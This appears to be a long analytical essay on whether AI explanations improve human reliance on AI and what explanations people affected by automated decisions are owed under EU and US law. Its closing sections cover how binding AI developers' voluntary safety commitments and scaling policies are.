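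Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, and average accuracy was 73.0 percent. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
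| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the researchers estimated the benefit of explanations at 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the explanations as heatmaps. They highlighted what the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. According to the article, this did not help. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though the heatmaps showed evidence of the fault.

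Heatmaps take some skill to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model that anyone can follow gives better results, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that multiplied each input by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's prediction. The model had either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Both versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so the main difference was how the researchers presented the model.

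In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw how the two-input model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input black box followed theirs, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see how the model worked corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result in a second experiment with 750 new participants and typical US prices.

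The researchers suspected that all the figures kept people from noticing how unusual the apartment was. When they added a message pointing out unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings almost disappeared. People who saw the workings also did better at correcting mistakes in an experiment where they estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. Both changes made people look at the apartment, without improving the explanation of the model.

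### Whether newer studies agree

Newer studies mostly find that explanations add little on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.09 means the average person with explanations outperforms about 54 percent of those without.

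Even this may overstate the benefit of explanations. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation, whether influence scores, counterfactuals or similar past examples, made no significant difference.

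Professional users can show the same pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI's prediction. Also seeing which parts of the image had influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

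These figures measure accuracy, so they could hide a rise in accepted errors like the one in the 100-case example. Some studies could not have detected such a rise. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice participants saw was correct, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. In a study like this, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy, even a bad explanation.

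Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of reliance separately. They gave 308 people hard factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, as chatbots usually do, and did not necessarily describe how the model reached it.

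The last two columns of the table show overall accuracy, calculated from the measured rates. The last column assumes people would behave the same way with a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
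| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow the chatbot more whether or not it was right. Sources increased the following of right answers and reduced the following of wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. But explanations raised agreement with right answers by more, so with a very accurate chatbot they would produce more correct answers in total than sources alone. (People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

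Explanations also made people less inclined to check. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 28 percent.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. These contradictions reduced agreement with the wrong answer, but people still agreed 69.7 percent of the time, down from 83.3 percent.

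A smaller experiment suggests why explanations can have mixed effects. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, gave 200 people AI advice on classifying prices. Explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI, but they also led people to see the AI as more competent and shift more responsibility to it, which increased over-reliance.

### The case for explanations from outcomes

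Some philosophers conclude that explanations matter much less than accuracy. A. J. London, for example, argues that doctors should not prefer a system that is easier to explain but less accurate, because its additional mistakes would harm patients. Buijsman agrees that outcomes matter but denies that a system's accuracy determines them, since they depend on what people do with its advice.

Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 86 percent of the time. People were right 55.5 percent of the time without it and 53.9 percent with it, because they kept their first answer 72 percent of the time when the AI disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, relying too much on the AI, among 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters whose AI was right 85 percent of the time put in less effort and did worse than those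 whose AI was right 75 percent of the time.

These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that influence scores and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in experiments. But he argues that participants were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so they had not really understood it. On this view, the experiments show that current methods explain badly but reveal little about what real understanding would achieve.

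That is a reasonable defence against many of the negative results, but it is weaker against the apartment experiments. People who saw the workings of the two-input model became better at predicting its prices. They were still no better at catching its large mistake. Knowing that a model adds 350,000 dollars per bathroom helps a person reproduce its price, but to see that the price is wrong, they also have to notice that three bathrooms are strange in a one-bedroom apartment.

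Another defence is that participants rarely get to learn when the AI is reliable. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The review had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not change this. Berger and colleagues point out that the typical study had a single session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and never told participants the correct answers.

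Only ten of the studies gave such feedback in any condition. People given explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. People given both did 0.30 better, although the credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This suggests that people can use explanations to decide when to follow an AI, provided they find out afterwards whether it was right.

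The evidence for this is still limited. It comes from 24 results with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 with explanations alone. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways, although the pattern held when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other study characteristics that Vaccaro's team recorded.

People who make high-impact decisions also tend to get poor feedback. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn less when feedback is late or unreliable. A welfare official usually finds out whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it, so she may learn about the AI's false alarms but seldom about the fraud it missed. An organisation could compensate by training staff on old cases with known outcomes, or by investigating a random sample of the claims the AI cleared.

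### Explanations that people can check

Explanations seem to help most when checking them is easier than doing the task from scratch. Buijsman cites two experiments, by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by de Jong and colleagues, in which researchers designed explanations for a particular task to make the AI's answer easier to check. Over-reliance fell and overall performance improved.

He also describes an experiment by Spatola, who had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. People who saw only answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and they relied on it just as much when its answers got worse. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. The tasks may explain the difference, since people can often follow the steps of a puzzle and find the faulty one, but have little way to check plausible facts about an unfamiliar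 subject.

Links to sources at least let people check the facts, but 189 of the 308 participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people answered correctly 37 percent of the time if they clicked and 24 percent if they did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and the sources in this experiment were mostly accurate.

When a decision follows written rules, an official can check it by comparing each stated reason with the rule and the file. A prediction is harder to check. An influence score can show her that a claim's rating depended mainly on the applicant's savings, but not whether the applicant is committing fraud. The score could still expose an absurd reason, as the heatmaps did, if she is looking for one and knows enough to recognise it.

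Explanations can also help experts decide whether to use an AI at all. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. They used the explanation to decide whether they or the AI should make a prediction, which is a different task from finding the fault in a single piece of advice.

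Changing how the AI presents its advice can also reduce over-reliance. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that acted as a devil's advocate and one that offered analysis without a direct recommendation. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. The AI that offered analysis reduced both kinds of mistake, but only when the AI performed poorly.

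Buijsman would go further and stop asking people to approve or reject an AI's verdict. He describes a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. He also describes a health insurer whose AI pays out straightforward claims automatically. Employees examine the remaining claims without seeing any AI advice, so they cannot over-rely on it, and whoever rejects a claim can give their own reasons. The AI in such arrangements must be accurate, but it doesn't have to be explainable.

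He accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions despite these difficulties, there is no reason to reject it based on outcomes. But he counts later corrections to decisions among the outcomes. An applicant who disputes the reasoning behind a refusal, not just the facts in the file, first has to know what the reasoning was.

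## What explanation is owed to people affected by a decision

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and independent tests have shown that the model is accurate and has the same error rates for men and women and for every ethnic group. The bank refuses an applicant and gives her no reason. She wants to know why she can't have the loan. The experiments on whether explanations help officials catch errors have little bearing on her complaint, since she isn't supervising the model. The strongest case for explanation starts from people in her position and doesn't depend on explanations proving that a system is reliable.

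### What the refused applicant lacks

In a hypothetical example, the model refuses 1,000 people, 950 of whom would have defaulted. Of the other 50, it refused 20 because of a wrong entry in their files, such as a debt belonging to someone with the same name. All 1,000 receive the same letter. A refused applicant who knows the model's record can calculate that she has a 5 percent chance of being among the 50, but she can't act on that number.

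If the letter mentioned an unpaid loan of 8,000 from 2024, each of the 20 would see the mistake at once, because they never took out such a loan. Applicants know things about their own lives that the bank doesn't, and with a reason they can tell which of those things to bring forward. A better model would put fewer people in this position, but it wouldn't help those still in it.

The other 30 have correct files, but the model's generalisations don't fit them. One might be a nurse whose income fell during a year of parental leave. She accepts every fact in the file but disputes what the model inferred from it. As Buijsman points out, she can make that objection only if she knows the reasoning behind the refusal.

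Even the 950 people the bank was right to refuse need to know why they were refused, so they can decide what to do next. Someone with too much debt could pay some of it off before applying again, while someone who has just changed jobs might only need to wait. Equal error rates also don't show whether the bank's rule was acceptable. A model that marked down everyone who had ever consulted a debt charity could have equal error rates, and many people would still object to it.

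### From a complaint to a right

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues from complaints like these that people have a right to an explanation. One of her examples is Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to score its teachers and used the scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

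She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what powerful people may do at their own discretion. Such a limit is justified if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only tolerable burdens. She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. This interest is weightiest in institutions that hold power over people who cannot avoid them. Punishment, for instance, is legitimate only if people had the chance to learn the rules and follow them.

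Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need evidence of wrongdoing, which an audit can supply more easily than an explanation for everyone. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have seen the problem, so Vredenburgh thinks they also need the employer's reasons for using the test.

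This example supports free legal help at least as much as it supports explanation, and Vredenburgh asks for both. She wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers who guide people through welfare systems. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

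She has in mind a more general explanation than an influence score. Decision-makers would have to state the rules in plain terms, give the main reasons for them, and describe what people usually need to do to get the result they want. Her example is an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in each of 26 fortnights. If that person claimed benefits only in the second half of the year, the algorithm could treat correct payments as a debt. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the algorithm had handled their own case.

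That worked because the real rule was simple. When a model is too complex to state as rules, Vredenburgh would often accept a simpler model that approximates it. Rudin's objection that nobody knows which cases such an approximation gets wrong applies here too. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and she makes the requirement stricter as the stakes rise. If a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that keep them from learning how to comply. For other benefits, a rougher explanation can be enough. She treats credit under US law as an entitlement, so on her view the bank's silence is unacceptable however accurate its model is.

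Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. According to a summary by MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, they accept that explanations sometimes matter but find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The loan example partly supports them. The 20 people with wrong entries might find the error by reading their files, although a long file is hard to check without knowing which entry affected the decision. Reading the file would not help the nurse, because nothing in it is false.

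### The comparison with medicine

London's case for putting accuracy first, as Buijsman presents it, relies on the fact that doctors have often reasonably used treatments because they helped, without knowing why they worked. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

Durán and Jongsma defend a related position that they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that an AI recommends if the AI is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not meet Durán and Jongsma's standard even if it scored well on tests, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality. M. Krishnan adds that anyone with the distribution of outcomes can check it for discrimination without needing explanations.

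The comparison confuses two things a patient might not know. One is the drug's mechanism, which is how it acts on the body. The other is the reason for prescribing it, which is that the patient has a certain condition and the drug has helped other people who had it. A doctor who doesn't know the mechanism can still give the reason, and the patient can question the diagnosis, ask about side effects or refuse. The loan applicant doesn't have the reason. She also can't refuse the decision, and the bank doesn't share her interests the way a doctor is supposed to share a patient's.

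Results are also harder to observe in lending. A bank that refuses someone never finds out whether she would have repaid, unless it lends to some people the model would have turned down. The 950 correct refusals in the example would in practice be an estimate. Applicants who contest their refusals are one of the few sources of information about mistakes, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to let applicants contest them.

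Buijsman compares the results-first view with John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But defendants have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on how often trials reach the right verdict. Buijsman cites Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that courts owe defendants the chance to present evidence even when the court would have reached the right verdict without it.

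London's argument remains strong for much of medicine. If an opaque system finds tumours that doctors miss, patients are worse off without it, and a doctor can usually confirm the finding with a test that both doctor and patient understand. Buijsman cites Chan, who argues that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires that doctors can explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A doctor who can point to a biopsy meets that requirement without explaining the AI that flagged the tumour. London's argument is much weaker when the system's output is itself the decision and the person has no choice but to accept it.

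### Whether human deciders meet the same standard

London's second argument is that people are bad at explaining their own decisions, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues raised the same objection to proposals to regulate AI, and argued that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. For example, a loan officer may sincerely say that he rejected an applicant because her income was too low, when he was actually influenced by her accent.

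This is a good objection to anyone who wants to see the inner workings of a model before allowing its use, since nobody inspects a loan officer's brain. It has less force against Vredenburgh, whose argument also covers human bureaucracies. Her first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whose judges are all human. She also asks only for the rule and the reasons that support its use, which other people can test without knowing the loan officer's true motives. For example, they can compare the stated income limit with the applicant's payslips and with the incomes of people who got loans.

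Many people who make decisions already have to meet this standard. British employers, for example, must give specific reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks for them. Buijsman adds that people's explanations are useful even when imperfect, because others can judge them before deciding whether to agree.

Where stated reasons are likely to hide the real ones, the law can rely on patterns in outcomes. Under US hiring guidelines, a group's success rate is a warning sign if it falls below about 80 percent of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, and the employer has to justify its procedure. Regulators can apply the same test to a model. The test is valuable for protecting women as a group, but it may not help an individual woman whose file contains an error.

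Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because software can produce explanations easily. This argument works only if those explanations are true, and the work on LIME and SHAP gives reason to doubt that. A better argument is that many lenders may use the same score, so one mistake would affect an applicant with all of them. Vredenburgh points out that detailed personal explanations matter less in a society where lenders have to use several different scoring models.

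### What the law already requires

Lawyers argued for years about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right to explanation. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in its preamble. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes the two camps, one of which held that courts should ignore the preamble on this point.

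In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that people have a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, which the Vienna court took as a clear sign that the information was false. An Austrian court had ruled in her favour in 2019, but the city authority that had to enforce the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough.

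According to the EU judgment, a person subject to a decision based solely on automated processing can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Because of the word "actually", a company cannot give her a plausible explanation based on some other model. The explanation must be short and easy to understand, so the company cannot satisfy the law by sending her a formula or a description of every step, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A lender could still choose a counterfactual that makes it look good, as the hypothetical bank did, but it must also let her understand which of her data it used.

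Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that the details were a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally defeat a request. The ruling partly solves the problem of false explanations, because an official who has the real calculation can compare it with the explanation, even though the customer may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. An expert in the case had proposed giving the customer a year's worth of other people's scores so that she could check for herself. Under the ruling, other people's data also go first to the authority or court.

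US credit law is older and more specific. Under rules that Chung and colleagues quote, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. They interpret this as ruling out any black-box model whose main factors the lender cannot isolate. They also warn that legal duties to explain can become a formality. A lender could run SHAP, report the top two factors and believe it had complied, even though those factors might not be why the application was rejected.

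### Article 86 and the delay to the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which leaves a gap when an employee signs off on the model's recommendation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024) covers such cases. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that relied on a high-risk system's output to make a decision about her, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment.

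It is hard to say whether she can use this right yet. The EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act in July 2026, with the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original timetable became unworkable because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
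| --- | --- | --- |
| Main rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, the right to explanation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Article 86 stands outside the postponed chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the EU also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no "high-risk" system for the article to cover. Under the amended text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, a bank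 that introduces a scoring model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Courts may read the provisions more generously. In the meantime, a refused applicant in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided that no human made the decision.

### Legitimate decisions and good predictions

Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. As Buijsman reads him, even a system with the best possible results would fall short if the people under it could not do both. This is a claim about legitimacy, meaning whether an institution is entitled to exercise its power over people. It seems right for the bank whose model gives no explanation. Better test results would give the applicant more reason to expect a correct decision,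 but she would still have no way to challenge the one she got.

A bad rule can also come with a good explanation. A lender could refuse everyone who has lived at their address for less than three years, and give that reason in its refusal letters. The reason would be true, short and easy to check, and applicants would know how long to wait. But the rule might predict repayment no better than chance, and nobody could tell that from the letters.

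## What a policy commitment binds an organisation to

A bank with a bad lending rule could also publish a promise to treat every applicant fairly. The promise would change nothing at the bank, because nobody could point to a decision that clearly broke it. The bank could instead promise to answer every complaint about a refusal within 30 days, and to pay the applicant 100 euros if it was late. Any applicant could then tell when an answer was late, and each late answer would cost the bank money.

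Four properties largely determine how tightly a commitment binds the organisation that makes it.

- Precision is whether a reader can tell beforehand what would count as a breach.
- Observability is whether outsiders can find out if the organisation is complying.
- Control over revision is who may change the commitment, and how quickly.
- The cost of breach is what the organisation loses when someone catches it, such as money, customers or staff.

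How firmly a commitment binds an organisation depends on the chance that a breach is detected, the penalty for it, and how hard the commitment is to rewrite. A weakness in one of these can cancel out strength in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has promised to delay a release until its safeguards are ready, and that waiting would cost it $50 million. Getting caught breaking the promise would cost it $200 million, but the chance of that is only 10 percent. The expected loss is $20 million, so a developer that cared only about money would break the promise. If outsiders could detect half of all breaches, the expected loss would rise to $100 million and the developer would wait. But if it could rewrite the promise first, at a cost of $15 million in bad publicity, it would do that and never be in breach.

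### When a promise is informative

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert can tell a listener through cheap talk when the two want slightly different things. Applied to AI, the expert could be a developer that knows how dangerous its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the listener the public, which knows only that every value is equally likely. The public wants restrictions that match the danger. The developer wants them lighter by some amount b, and everyone knows this.

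The developer wants restrictions to be lower than the public does by an amount b, so it can't report the exact danger and be believed. If the public took its figures at face value, the developer would understate each one by b. It can credibly report only rough categories. If b is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the most informative arrangement has two categories, "moderate" below 0.7 and "severe" above it. The public sets restrictions at 0.35, the middle of the range, when it hears "moderate", and at 0.85 when it hears "severe". A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. But a model at 0.65 gets the same label and restrictions as one at 0.05.

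The number of usable categories is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b measures the gap between the two sides' interests. This maximum grows without limit as their interests converge. When b reaches 0.25, only one category remains, so the public learns nothing.

A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously is cheap talk. It can still be somewhat informative if the developer and the public want nearly the same thing. The model also suggests that vague pledges aren't always the result of careless drafting, since a developer with different interests could not make a more precise statement believable anyway. (The model covers a single exchange. A developer that expects to make many more statements also has a reputation to protect.)

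A developer can persuade customers that it is careful by doing something that a careless developer would find too expensive. Michael Spence analysed such signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. The table applies his idea, with invented figures, to a developer that would gain 100 million dollars in contracts if customers thought it careful.

| Signal | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Who sends it |
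| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing safety principles | 1 million | 1 million | Both |
| Funding a large safety institute | 60 million | 60 million | Both |
| Promising no release until the model passes an outside test | 20 million | 160 million | Only the careful one |

To tell customers anything, the promise must cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Expense alone is not enough, as the institute shows. This promise would cost the careless developer more because its model would take much longer to pass the test, but only if the developer has to wait for the model to pass. If a careless developer could win the contracts and then cancel the promise, it would make the promise too, and customers would learn nothing from it.

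Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied another solution in separate papers in 1981. They considered sellers who can keep quiet about their product but can't lie about it, because buyers can check what they disclose or because laws penalise false statements. If five developers had models that scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and all five kept quiet, the public would assume the average of 50 for each. The developers with 90 and 70 would therefore publish. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 would publish as well, and then the one with 30. The public could then conclude that the only silent developer had scored 10, even though nobody had forced it to publish anything.

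The argument fails if a developer could have an innocent reason for staying silent. Suppose there are five more developers that never ran the test and whose models are equally safe on average. The developers with 30 and 10 can now stay silent and be mistaken for them. The public's estimate for a silent developer is then about 41, so the developer with 30 benefits from not disclosing. A pledge to run a particular test by a particular date helps here even without a promise about the result, because a developer that has made it can no longer plausibly claim to have nothing to report.

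### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let people attack their models to find flaws, to report what the models could and could not do, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

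*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments, using what they had published by the end of 2024. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For instance, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, but no one had defined what that required.

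The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. Securing model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, and none got full marks.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company kept its commitment, not that they found a breach. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they secure model weights, since the details could help a thief. Suppose 30 percent of companies with good security publish proof of it, and companies with bad security can't. If good and bad security initially seemed equally likely, a zero would lower the probability of good security only from 50 to about 41 percent.

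However, security does not justify all of the non-disclosure. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on model weights. Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Wang and colleagues conclude that the other companies could probably disclose more without endangering anything.

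A point could also mean less than it seems to. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. OpenAI had the top score but did not earn the point for reporting limitations.

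The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, signing early reflected a company's existing business and may have bound it to very little. To find out whether commitments change behaviour, the researchers suggest that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment six months after making it.

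### How developers have rewritten their own rules

Safety frameworks describe how developers will test their most capable models and what they will do if a model reaches specified levels of danger. These frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, but each developer writes its own and can change it.

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.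 It describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic cannot yet match the protections of its competitors with such models and has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, when stopping would harm its position most.

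Other parts of the new policy make Anthropic easier to observe. The company promises to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Roughly once a year, an outside organisation will review whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, outside experts will receive a nearly complete copy and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic also promises not to use employment agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

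Anthropic controls revisions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, lists four revisions since February.

Some earlier changes were small but came at important moments. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to withstand, and it put that standard into effect for the first time in the same month. Anthropic says the change has little effect on risk because so few employees could steal a model. That may be correct,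 but an outsider would find it hard to tell this apart from a company weakening a standard just before it had to meet it.

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, for the first time since 2023. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

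Promises that depend on rivals can work if each company can see what the others are doing. Two developers that would each stop if the other did could then both stop. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of the situations described in its policy applies. And while both policies were in force, a single careless rival could have freed Anthropic from its promise to delay and given OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements.

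### When changing the rules is reasonable

Speaking for himself, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

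An organisation can have good reasons not to be bound in that way. Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy when language models did little more than chat, so it had to guess what later ones would need. Some guesses were bad. For example, a rule requiring a full set of tests every three months led staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and Anthropic extended the interval to six months.

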